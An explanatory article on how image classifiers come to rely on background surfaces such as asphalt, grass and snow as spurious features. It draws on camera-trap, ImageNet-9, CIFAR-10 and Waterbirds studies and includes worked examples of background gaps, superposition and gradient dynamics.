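# Background Surfaces such as Asphalt and Grass as Spurious Features in Image Classifiers

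## Why a background can predict a label

An image classifier assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "dog". Engineers train a neural network to do this by showing it thousands of labelled photographs, and the network learns to use whatever in the pictures goes with the labels, often including the surface behind the object. Trucks mostly stand on roads and dogs often stand on lawns, so a network can label many photographs correctly by telling asphalt from grass. Researchers call such a cue a spurious feature because it goes with the label in the training photographs but is not part of what defines the object.

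The example of asphalt and grass comes from *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026), which examined a network that had learned five small classification tasks one after another. Several of the features that mattered most appeared to respond to these two surfaces.

### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Roughly, each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function to them and passes the results to the next layer. A layer's outputs for one image are its activations, and each position in that list is a neuron. A layer with 768 neurons therefore turns a photograph into 768 numbers, or a point in a 768-dimensional space. The last layer, called the head, has one list of weights per class. It computes each class's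 score by multiplying each activation by the matching weight and adding up the products. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

During training, a program computes scores for a batch of labelled photographs, uses a loss function to measure how far those scores are from the correct labels, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It then repeats this with the next batch. The loss depends only on the scores and the labels, and the labels don't indicate which part of the picture is the truck. A pattern in the road surface can therefore lower the loss as much as a pattern in the wheels, provided it occurs with the label as reliably.

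Suppose the training set holds 200 photographs:

| | On asphalt | On grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Dogs | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The surface is a background confounder, a property of the scene behind the object that is correlated with the label in the training data but does not define the class. Wheels are a core feature, a property of the object that defines the class.

The rule "asphalt means truck, grass means dog" gets 95 trucks and 95 dogs right, which is 190 out of 200, or 95%. If the surfaces are swapped, so that 95 trucks stand on grass and 95 dogs on asphalt, the same rule gets 10 out of 200 right, or 5%. If the surface has nothing to do with the label, the rule scores 50%. A test set from the same source as the training set has about the same counts, so the rule scores about 95% there too. Its failure shows only in the two small cells of the table, trucks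 on grass and dogs on asphalt, where it gets every picture wrong.

A rule that labels any photograph with wheels a truck would still work after the swap, but it may not score highest on the training data. If bushes or the edge of the frame hide the wheels in 20 of the 100 truck photographs, the wheel rule scores 90%, less than the asphalt rule.

### Where the correlation comes from, and when it is worth using

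Backgrounds correlate with labels partly because trucks need roads and cows need pasture, and partly because of how people take photographs. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) note that photographers favour well-lit, well-focused pictures with the subject in the centre. Large collections such as ImageNet, a standard set of labelled web photographs, average over the habits of many photographers, but the context around an object can still be strongly biased.

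A background can predict a label even when no photographer chooses the scene. Beery and her co-authors worked with images from camera traps. Biologists leave these cameras in the wild, where heat or motion triggers them. Each camera records one unchanging scene, and each location in the data has its own mix of species, so the background carries information about which animal is likely to appear.

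A classifier can be right to use that information. In the table, asphalt is 19 times as common behind trucks as behind dogs. If the shape alone in a blurred photograph favours "dog" by three to one but the background is asphalt, the combined odds are 19 to 3 in favour of "truck". "Truck" is then the better guess, with a probability of about 86%. A classifier that ignored the surface would make more errors on photographs like these. People similarly use the road to recognise a distant shape on a motorway as a vehicle.

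But the 19 in this calculation comes from the training set. Where the surfaces are swapped, the odds that the same blurred picture shows a dog are 57 to 1, yet the classifier still applies the old ratio and calls it a truck. So people who call context evidence and people who call it a failure mostly disagree about where the classifier will be used. The training counts probably hold well enough for sorting holiday pictures. For a camera on a car, the dog on the asphalt is the case that matters, and the training set has only five examples of it. The 200 photographs contain no information about where the classifier will be used, so they cannot settle which situation applies.

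### Cows, huskies and a doubtful tank

Beery and her co-authors opened their paper with three pictures of cows that they had run through a commercial image tagger. For a cow on a pasture, the tagger returned "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore but no animal. For another beach scene, it returned "mammal" but not "cow". The three chosen pictures only illustrate the problem, and the paper's main evidence is its camera-trap experiment.

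That experiment used 57,868 images of 15 animal classes from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. The researchers took a network pretrained on ImageNet, trained it further on images from ten of the cameras, and tested it on other images from those ten and on images from nine unfamiliar ones. With empty frames removed, it mislabelled 19.06% of the images from familiar cameras and 41.04% of those from unfamiliar ones. The two test sets covered the same species and region and had a similar mix of classes.

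How much of this is the background? The researchers also ran the test on images cropped to a box around the animal, which removes most of the scenery. Errors fell to 8.14% at familiar cameras and 19.56% at unfamiliar ones. The gap shrinks from about 22 percentage points to about 11, which fits a large role for the scenery. Yet the error still more than doubles at a new location. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle change along with the scenery, and the crop leaves those in. The experiment measures the cost of moving to a new place, then, and only indirectly the cost of relying on the ground behind the animal. (The dataset remains in use: *WildIng* (2026), a paper on recognising wildlife across regions, pairs it with photographs from the African savanna.)

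*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro et al., 2016) introduced LIME, a method that marks the parts of an input on which a prediction depends. To test whether LIME helped people spot a bad classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained one to distinguish wolves from huskies. They picked 20 photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then fitted a simple classifier to the activations of an early layer in an existing network. On 60 other images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

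They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 named the snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, three still trusted it and 25 named the snow.

The husky experiment shows that a classifier can rely on snow and that people may miss it. It does not show that ordinary training produces such a classifier, because Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately removed every counterexample. Retellings tend to leave this out, as the essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* complains. *Where is the Truth?* (Busch, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) cites the study but swaps the animals, putting the huskies on the snow instead of the wolves.

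The same essay disputes an older story, in which an army trains a network to spot tanks and discovers that it has learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. Its author found no primary source for the story, and the many versions contradict each other on nearly every detail. The story most likely began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In an email reproduced in the LessWrong post *machine learning and unintended consequences*, Fredkin recalls standing up after a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, and suggesting that the network had merely picked up the weather. No one is known to have checked whether he was right, so the story is not evidence about networks.

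### A surface as a direction

All these tests measure only a classifier's outputs. To tell whether a network still encodes asphalt after it has learned something else, we need a way to describe its internal representations.

The usual starting point is the feature, a pattern in the input that a layer encodes. Masip and colleagues work with the common assumption that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. For an image $x$, the activations $a(x)$ are then a sum:

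$$a(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is how strongly pattern $i$ is present in the image, and the feature vector $\phi_i$ gives the direction and length with which the layer encodes it. Since the head only multiplies and adds, the score for a class with weights $w$ splits up in the same way (leaving out a constant):

$$w \cdot a(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,(w \cdot \phi_i)$$

If a road photograph contains asphalt at strength 2, and the dot product of the truck weights and the asphalt vector is 0.5, the asphalt adds 1 to the truck score, whether or not the photograph contains a truck.

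This formula separates three meanings of "persistence". Asphalt may still appear in the new photographs, which $f_i(x)$ captures. The network may still encode it, which requires $\phi_i$ to be nonzero. The head may still use it, which depends on $w \cdot \phi_i$. A head cannot use a surface that the layer has stopped encoding, but a layer can easily keep encoding a surface that the head ignores.

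How far to trust the assumption of directions is an open question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, lists much support for the assumption and several counterexamples, and concludes that it is a useful approximation in some settings.

A feature such as asphalt often has no neuron of its own. Under the superposition hypothesis, a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions, so the feature vectors have to overlap. For example, a layer with two neurons could encode three features as vectors spaced evenly around a circle, with wheels at $(1, 0)$, asphalt at $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and beak at $(-0.5, -0.87)$. If the first neuron's value is −0.5, the image may contain asphalt or a beak, and that value alone isn't enough to tell which. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

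One can still recover a feature by measuring the activations along its vector. An image with only wheels gives 1 for wheels and −0.5 for the other two features. An image with both wheels and asphalt gives 0.5 for each, half its true strength. Packing features this tightly works only if they seldom occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, explains more generally that most of the possible interference never happens when few features are active in any one image. But trucks and asphalt often occur together, which is why asphalt can become a spurious feature. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, observe that researchers have mostly studied superposition with sparse, uncorrelated features, so the standard picture may fit a background confounder less well than it fits other features.

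The evidence that real networks do this is decent but indirect. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues point to InceptionV1, an image classifier in which the share of polysemantic neurons grows with depth, though the same layer can contain both clean and polysemantic neurons. Barez and colleagues caution that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues report that certain neurons in language models are as sparse a set of units as the ones that sparse autoencoders produce. (A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry matches one feature.) In vision, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues treat mixed responses in single units as an obstacle to explaining a network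 neuron by neuron in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024).

### Learning one task after another

Everything so far assumes that the network trains on all the photographs together. In continual learning, one network learns a sequence of tasks without full access to the earlier data. Researchers usually create the sequence by splitting an existing dataset. For example, they split CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, into five tasks of two classes each. Each task has its own counts of how often each background appears with each class, so asphalt may separate the two classes almost perfectly in one task and be useless in the next.

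The sequence of tasks comes in two common forms. In task-incremental learning, each task has its own head and the network is given the task at test time, so it only has to choose between that task's classes. In class-incremental learning, a single head covers all the classes seen so far, and the network has to distinguish classes that never appeared together in training. If the first task is cars against birds and the second is trucks against dogs, asphalt predicts the right class in both tasks when the heads are separate. When the head is shared, asphalt still rules out birds and dogs, but the network needs another feature to tell a car from a truck.

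Forgetting is the loss of performance on earlier tasks after training on later ones. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums involving the number one until it answered them all, and then on 17 sums involving the number two. After a single round on the new sums, it could no longer answer the old ones properly. Masip and colleagues trace such losses to changes in individual features. A feature's vector may shrink or turn towards others, which makes the information harder to recover, or the head may keep using the feature's old direction after the feature has moved. Researchers generally treat forgetting as damage, but it might be useful when a classifier relies on a background confounder. Busch and colleagues imagine a biologist who discovers that a classifier relies on snow and trains it further on pictures where snow doesn't predict the label, hoping that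 it will stop using snow but still recognise the animals. If the head stops using snow while the layer that feeds it still encodes snow, a later task in which snow is informative again could quickly restore the classifier's reliance on it.

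## ImageNet-9: how much classifiers use the background

Measuring how much a classifier relies on the background requires changing the background while keeping the object the same. The camera-trap comparison also changed the lighting and viewing angle, and the husky classifier's makers trained it on photographs they had picked to mislead it. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ordinary ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Researchers still use the resulting dataset, ImageNet-9.

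### Cutting the photographs apart

ImageNet has a thousand mostly narrow classes, including more than a hundred kinds of dog. Xiao and colleagues merged 370 of them into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, musical instrument, primate and fish. They grouped the classes using WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, so every ImageNet class filed under "bird" went into the bird class. They needed broad classes because only some of the photographs come with a bounding box, a rectangle marking the object's location, and the narrow classes had too few photographs with one. Each of the nine classes has 5,045 training images and 450 test images.

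The crude way to remove an object is to blank out its whole bounding box. For a finer cut, the researchers used GrabCut, a program that estimates which pixels inside the box belong to the object. It makes mistakes, so they checked the test images by hand and threw out the bad cuts. Recombining the pieces gave them seven variants of the original images:

| Variant | Object | Background | What a classifier can still use |
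|---|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged | everything |
| Only-BG-B | black rectangle | unchanged | background, and the size of the box |
| Only-BG-T | covered with tiled background | unchanged | background |
| No-FG | black silhouette | unchanged | background and the object's outline |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black | object |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | random, from the same class | object and a typical background |
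| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | random, from a random class | object; the background is uninformative |
| Mixed-Next | unchanged | random, from the next class in the list | object; the background always suggests the same wrong class |

For the tiled variant, the researchers took the largest strip of background outside the box and repeated it over the hole. They avoided software that fills holes with plausible content, because it might have learned to fill a gap on a flower with an insect.

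### How far the background gets on its own

Xiao and colleagues first trained networks on images without objects and tested them on ordinary photographs. Accuracy was 42.1% for the network trained on images with black rectangles, 48.9% for the one trained on images with silhouettes, and 49.1% for the one trained on tiled images. Random guessing among the nine classes would give 11.1%.

Some of this accuracy may come from the size of the box covering the object rather than from the background, since a large box suggests a different animal from a small one. To check, the researchers took a network trained only on cut-out objects, without backgrounds, and tested it on the background-only images. It scored about 23%, and they attribute the excess over chance to the size of the box. A network trained on Mixed-Rand, where object size was harder to exploit, scored about 15%. Box size therefore gives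 some information about the class, but far too little to explain accuracy of 40 to 50%.

That result shows that backgrounds carry a lot of information about the label, but not that a network uses them when it could look at the object instead. Better evidence for that comes from a network trained on the original photographs, objects included. It still got 40.5% right on tiled images with no object in them, so it had learned almost as much about backgrounds as a network trained on backgrounds alone.

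### The background gap

When an object is present, the two Mixed variants show how much the background changes the answer. The background gap is the difference between them:

$$\text{background gap} = \text{accuracy on Mixed-Same} - \text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}$$

Xiao and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard network with 50 layers, on a set of ImageNet photographs from the same nine classes that is about four times the size of ImageNet-9. It scored 89.9% on Mixed-Same and 75.6% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 14.3 percentage points. On a test set of 4,050 images, that is about 580 more errors on Mixed-Rand, even though the objects are still clearly visible.

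The same network scored 96.3% on the original photographs, 20.7 points higher than on Mixed-Rand. But 6.4 of those points are lost even when the object is pasted onto a background from its own class, perhaps because of rough edges or leftover traces of the old scene. Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand share these flaws, so comparing them with each other, rather than with the originals, mostly cancels the flaws out. However, the backgrounds in Mixed-Same match only loosely. The bird class covers 52 ImageNet classes, so a garden bird in front of a seabird's ocean counts as a bird on a matching background. The gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand therefore probably understates how much a classifier gains from an object's typical surroundings.

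A ResNet-50 trained on all thousand ImageNet classes had a gap of only 6.0 points, with 82.3% accuracy on matching backgrounds and 76.3% on random ones. Across the architectures tested, the gap ran from about 6 to 14 points for ImageNet-trained networks and from about 13 to 22 for those trained on the nine classes. The nine-class ResNet-50 had a larger gap than the ImageNet-trained one mainly because it was much more accurate when the background matched. On random backgrounds the two did almost equally well, at 75.6% and 76.3%. A large gap can mean that a classifier loses a lot from a wrong background or that it gains a lot from a right one, so the gap is easier to interpret alongside the two accuracies.

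### Worst cases, typical cases and a partial cure

Besides testing random backgrounds, Xiao and colleagues searched for backgrounds that would make a classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. They found at least one for 87.5% of the objects.

This figure measures the worst case, and searching many backgrounds per object will find rare failures. Still, some backgrounds fooled the network repeatedly. The most effective backgrounds from insect photographs made a ResNet-50 answer "insect" for up to 52% of non-insect objects. The problem is much rarer in unedited photographs. In about 3% of cases, the network classified the object correctly on a random background but gave the full image the same wrong label as the background alone.

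Backgrounds help far more often than they hurt. The researchers found that a network classified about 35% of the test images correctly in full but incorrectly once the object was pasted onto a random background. They describe these images as requiring the background. That seems too strong, because pasting alone lowered the network's accuracy from 86.0% on the original photographs to 73.8% on Mixed-Same. Some of the 35% must be images it got wrong because of the pasting.

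An obvious way to reduce a classifier's reliance on the background is to train it on images whose backgrounds are unrelated to the class. A network trained on Mixed-Rand scored 71.5% on Mixed-Rand test images, against 53.6% for one trained on the original photographs, and was close to chance on backgrounds alone. On ordinary photographs it did worse, 73.2% against 86.0%. A network trained on Mixed-Same, where the background still predicts the class, also scored only 75.0% on ordinary photographs. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from training on pasted images, and less than two points from losing the background as a cue.

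### Do more accurate classifiers rely on it less?

In 2020, Xiao and colleagues compared five networks trained on ImageNet and found that the more accurate ones tended to have smaller background gaps. The least accurate, a small MobileNet with 67.9% accuracy on ImageNet, had a gap of 13.6 points, and the most accurate, with 80.0%, had a gap of 7.8. The trend was loose, though. EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50 had almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 77.2% and 77.6%, but gaps of 11.9 and 6.0 points.

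Better networks also tended to do better on backgrounds alone. The weakest of the five classified 15.7% of the tiled images correctly, and the strongest 20.6%. These findings are compatible because a network can encode the scenery in more detail and also encode the object so well that the scenery rarely affects the answer. Accuracy on backgrounds alone measures how well the head can classify images without an object, whereas the gap measures how often the background changes the answer when an object is present.

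### Newer models

Later models do much better on ImageNet-9, but the gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand hasn't closed. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) tested DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained on unlabeled photographs. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them. The middle-sized DINOv2 scored 93.1% on Mixed-Same and 87.1% on Mixed-Rand. This 6.0-point gap is the same as that of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 from 2020, although this model makes about half as many errors on random backgrounds.

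Aniraj and colleagues also report smaller gaps for networks trained on ImageNet alone than for DINOv2, so training on more data without labels does not guarantee a smaller gap. Their method uses one network to process the whole image and select the patches that seem to show the object, and a second to classify the image from those patches only. This cut the gap to 2.4 points. Some reliance on the background may remain because the first network still receives the whole image and can select background patches.

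| Model | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, nine classes | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 | Xiao and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 | Xiao and colleagues |
| DINOv2, middle-sized | 93.1% | 87.1% | 6.0 | Aniraj and colleagues |
| DINOv2, large | 95.5% | 90.2% | 5.3 | Aniraj and colleagues |
| Two-stage masking | 93.5% | 91.1% | 2.4 | Aniraj and colleagues |

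The training objective also seems to matter. In *LeVLJEPA*, Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) compared the objective of CLIP, the best-known method for training networks to match images with captions, with a variant called SigLIP and a new objective of their own. All three networks had the same design and were trained on the same 92 million image-caption pairs. With a newly trained head on each frozen network, the three classified ordinary images about equally well, but the researchers report that the one trained with the new objective was more robust to backgrounds.

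Overall scores hide large differences between classes. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested several versions of CLIP on 33,000 images with varied backgrounds. Mostly the same classes lost accuracy in every version, although accuracy on one class fell by about 80% in one version and about 20% in another. The paper concludes that the problem lies mainly in the data and the classes rather than in any particular model.

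Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested this more strictly. Li took 40 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies from 63.1% to 88.9% and pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background, using photographs from COCO, a collection in which annotators have outlined the objects. A pairing gives each object its own background, such as truck on sea and cat on grass. Li used half of the classifiers to find which of the 40,320 possible pairings reduced accuracy most, then tested that pairing on the other half with new photographs. After Li excluded classifiers that changed their answers merely because of the pasting, the remaining 14 averaged 50.3% accuracy on random pairings and 43.7% on the pairing chosen as hardest.

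The 6.6-point loss may seem small for a pairing picked out of 40,320, and most of it comes from aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on sea. Without those labels, the loss is only about 3 points. Some single combinations lose much more. Accuracy for trucks was 18.9 points lower on grass than on plain grey, and 14.8 points lower on a concrete wall. Accuracy for dogs barely changed on either background. In the dog-and-truck example from the previous section, then, grass does little to help a classifier recognise a dog but hurts its recognition of a truck.

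How rare a combination of object and background is in COCO only partly matches how much it reduced accuracy. Trucks on sea were a damaging combination, and the sea appears in only 2% of COCO's truck photographs. But accuracy fell most for aeroplanes on buildings, and buildings appear in 37% of its aeroplane photographs. The test isn't conclusive, because COCO may be a poor guide to the ImageNet photographs that these classifiers learned from.

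Li also found that the weakest classifiers lost the most, as the 2020 trend suggests. But when one classifier was reliably ahead of another overall, the hardest pairing never reliably reversed their order. Choosing the more accurate model therefore remains a reasonable way to get one that handles odd backgrounds better. Li's paper is a recent single-author preprint, although he chose the main tests before seeing the scores.

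ImageNet-9 now serves mostly as a source of matched images. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand images of the same object to follow a cue through a network. *DECAF* (You, 2026) applies a similar idea to 72 models. It gradually reveals two images that differ only in background and records how the difference between their scores develops. The difference may build steadily towards its final value, go in the opposite direction for a while, or grow and then vanish once both images are complete. The size of a model's response to a background is a poor guide to how the background affects its answer. Among cases with nearly the same total response, the pattern of development matched the model's separately measured behaviour 96.4% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the size of the response alone.

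### Nine classes, ten classes, a thousand

How useful a background is depends on what the classifier has to tell apart. Grass may separate dogs from trucks, but it can't separate a beagle from a basset hound, because both appear on lawns. With a thousand classes, many share the same surroundings, so a network has to use parts of the object to make few errors.

In *Temporal Slowness in Central Vision Drives Semantic Object Learning*, Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2026) trained a network without labels on video from head-mounted cameras, froze it and trained two heads on its activations. One head learned the ten classes of STL-10, a small set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and the other learned the thousand classes of ImageNet. They then applied Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions that contribute most to a class's score, to both heads on the same STL-10 images.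 Grad-CAM often highlighted grass or sky for the ten-class head, whereas for the thousand-class head it highlighted parts such as wheels and an aeroplane's wing.

Both heads received the same frozen activations, so the network encoded the grass and the wheels in either case, and the heads differed only in how they used this information. Last-layer retraining, which repairs classifiers that rely on backgrounds, exploits the same separation between features and head. However, the evidence is only a few example images from one network, with no count of how often each pattern occurred. The ImageNet head was also trained on more than a million photographs, many times the number in STL-10, so the number of classes wasn't the only difference.

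In a more controlled test, finer labels reduced the gap only slightly. Xiao and colleagues picked 16 ImageNet classes from each of their nine groups, 144 in all, and trained networks on the same photographs with labels ranging from the 144 classes to the nine groups. The gap was 13.3 points with the finest labels, 2.3 points smaller than with the coarsest. Training on more photographs made no noticeable difference. They had hoped that finer labels or more photographs would explain why the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had less than half the gap of its nine-class counterpart, but concluded that they did not know why.

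The two results can both be right. Finer labels push a network to encode muzzles and ears, but they don't discourage it from using grass to narrow the answer down to dogs. The gap measures confusion between broad groups, where grass still helps. The claim that a thousand classes force a network to use object parts is therefore better supported than the claim that they prevent it from using backgrounds.

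### Background colour in CIFAR-10, and what changes with two classes

Schaumlöffel and colleagues argue that datasets with ten classes are unsuitable for testing object recognition. They cite *Better May Not Be Fairer*, by Chiu, Chen and Ma (2022), as having found that models reach high accuracy on CIFAR-10 from background colours alone. However, the main experiments in that paper measure how accuracy varies with background colour within each class. Chiu, Chen and Ma labelled every CIFAR-10 test image by hand with the main colour of its background, choosing from seven colours and "other". They then trained an ordinary ResNet-18, which got about 95% of the test images right. In classes such as aeroplane, bird and deer, its accuracy on the worst colour was far below the class average. Pretraining on ImageNet did not remove the unevenness.

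Uneven accuracy suggests that background colour matters to the network, but it doesn't reveal how far colour alone would get. The published colour counts do allow an estimate. Each class has 1,000 test images, and for four of the classes the counts are:

| Background colour | Dog | Truck | Horse | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 271 | 121 | 493 | 453 |
| Grey | 90 | 180 | 29 | 58 |
| Blue | 124 | 278 | 108 | 179 |
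| White | 39 | 187 | 41 | 32 |
| Black | 81 | 24 | 50 | 32 |
| Brown | 297 | 177 | 251 | 237 |
| Red | 58 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Other | 40 | 31 | 21 | 9 |

The best rule that uses only the colour label predicts the most common class for each colour. With all ten classes, it predicts "deer" for green, "ship" for blue and so on, and gets 23.0% right, which is better than the 10% from guessing but still low. With only dogs and trucks, it predicts "truck" for grey, blue and white backgrounds and "dog" for the rest. It gets 645 trucks and 747 dogs right, or 69.6%.

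Dogs and trucks are a typical pair. Averaged over all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the best colour rule is right 69.2% of the time. Knowing the colour removes about 38% of the errors that guessing would make between two classes, compared with about 14% among ten. Accuracy varies widely between pairs, from 85.9% for deer against ships, since deer mostly appear against green and ships against blue, to 55.0% for horses against birds, where guessing would get 50%.

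These figures probably understate how much backgrounds reveal about the class in CIFAR-10. A label such as "grey" covers asphalt, walls and overcast skies, which a network could tell apart by texture or position. On ImageNet-9, networks that saw the whole background classified 40 to 50% of images correctly among nine classes. But even a good background rule misclassifies many images, and training keeps lowering the loss on those, so it still pushes a network that separates dogs from trucks to encode wheels, though less strongly than if the backgrounds were uninformative.

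The same counts show how much a background's usefulness can change between tasks in a sequence such as Split CIFAR-10. A grey background favours "truck" over "dog" by two to one. If the next task is horses against birds, a grey background favours "bird" by the same ratio, but only 87 of the 2,000 images have one, compared with 270 in the dog-and-truck task.

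## Waterbirds: why training settles on the background

ImageNet-9 measures how much a trained classifier depends on the background, but it is poorly suited to studying how that dependence arises, because nobody controlled how often each background appeared with each class. Waterbirds, a small and widely used dataset, fixes that proportion. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to study classifiers that do well on average but badly on unusual examples.

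They took photographs from a collection that comes with an outline of every bird, cut the birds out and pasted them onto scenes from a second collection. Gulls, puffins, mallards and other seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water scenes are oceans and lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type have the matching kind of scene behind them:

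| | On water | On land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 | 1,113 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 | 3,682 |

The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background is the spurious feature, and the bird's shape and plumage are core features. A rule that uses only the background gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%.

Each combination of bird and scene is a group, and worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst:

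$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ \text{accuracy on group } g$$

The scene rule scores 0% on birds in unusual scenes. The test set shows each type of bird in both kinds of scene equally often, because it is small, and if only 5% of its images were unusual, there would be too few to measure accuracy on them. The reported average accuracy weights each combination of bird and scene by its share of the training set, to imitate a test set from the same source. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of that average, so a classifier could get every one of them wrong and still score 98.8%.

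The researchers took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, minimising the average loss over 300 passes through the data. It ended up classifying every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On the test images it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. Whatever the network had learned about those 56 images, much of it did not carry over to new waterbirds on land. (The scene isn't the only thing working against this group. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one in training, which also pushes doubtful cases towards "landbird".)

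### A head start for the background

A model with two weights shows why the background comes first. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, with both equally common. The background $x_b$ is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land, and it agrees with the label 95% of the time. The core feature $x_c$ is $+0.3$ for every waterbird and $-0.3$ for every landbird. It is always right, but it is a small number, much as the shape of a beak might change a layer's activations less than a whole lake does. The model computes a score

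$$s = w_b x_b + w_c x_c$$

and predicts "waterbird" when the score is positive. This is logistic regression, whose loss on one example is $\log(1 + e^{-ys})$. Gradient descent moves each weight by a step size times the average, over all examples, of

$$y\,x\,p_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad p_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{ys}},$$

where $p_{\text{wrong}}$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong label. An example that the model already gets right with confidence therefore barely moves the weights.

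Both weights start at zero, so every score is zero and $p_{\text{wrong}}$ is 0.5 for every example. The background agrees with the label in 95% of the examples and disagrees in 5%, so its gradient is $0.5 \times (0.95 - 0.05) = 0.45$. The gradient for the core feature is $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$. The background weight therefore grows three times as fast at first, although the core feature is the better predictor.

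With a step size of 1, training then goes like this:

| Step | Background weight | Core weight | Probability of the right label, matching scene | Probability of the right label, wrong scene | Gradient for the core weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 62% | 40% | 0.12 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 89% | 16% | 0.04 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 95% | 14% | 0.03 |
| 260 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 98% | 50% | 0.01 |

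After one step, the model classifies a bird correctly only if the scene matches, and it gets all of those birds right. As it grows more confident about these birds, which make up 95% of the examples, they stop contributing and the core weight loses most of its gradient. The model starts to get the other 5% right only after about 260 steps.

If training went on forever, the background weight would settle near 1.5 while the core weight kept growing, so the core feature, the bird, would eventually decide every case. In this model, the background's head start only delays that outcome, but stopping at step 50 would leave a classifier that relies on the background.

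The real network starts out the same way. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training after one pass through the data, it scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, close to what the scene rule would give. After 300 passes the worst group had risen to 60.0%, but by then the network classified all its training images correctly, so little gradient was left to improve it. A network with millions of weights can fit a waterbird on land by memorising the picture, whereas the two-weight model can do so only by using the core feature.

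### Memorising the exceptions

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when a model is large enough to fit every training image. They passed the Waterbirds images through a frozen ResNet-18, multiplied the activations by a random matrix, and trained a logistic regression on the outputs. They varied the model's size by changing the number of rows in the matrix from 1 to 10,000. They also weighted the loss so that each of the four groups counted equally, the obvious remedy for rare groups.

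A model with 90 random outputs, too small to fit all its training images, had the lowest worst-group error, 26.6%. Among models large enough to fit them all, the lowest was 42.4%, although average error fell as models got larger.

Their explanation depends on how many images each rule gets wrong, since the model has to memorise those. The scene rule fails on 240 of the 4,795 training images. If a rule based on the bird failed on 10% of them, perhaps because some birds are small or face away, the model would have to memorise about 480. Training a large model tends towards the solution with the smallest weights that fits all the data. Every memorised image adds to the weights, so training tends to favour the scene rule.

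This suggests throwing most of the data away. Keeping 56 images from each of the four groups leaves 224. The scene rule now fails on 112 of them and the bird rule on only about 22, so the bird rule has fewer exceptions for the model to fit. Large models trained on this subset, less than 5% of the Waterbirds images, matched or beat the best small models trained on all of them. Giving the rare groups more weight instead didn't help the large models, because once a model can fit every image, the weighting no longer affects which solution training approaches.

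They also proved a version of the argument for a linear model that can use extra noise inputs to memorise training images. With enough noise inputs, its worst-group error is at least two thirds, while a model without them can stay below a quarter. The proof assumes at most one exception in about 2,000 training images, which is far more extreme than Waterbirds. It therefore shows that the mechanism is possible, but the size of the effect in practice has to be measured by experiment.

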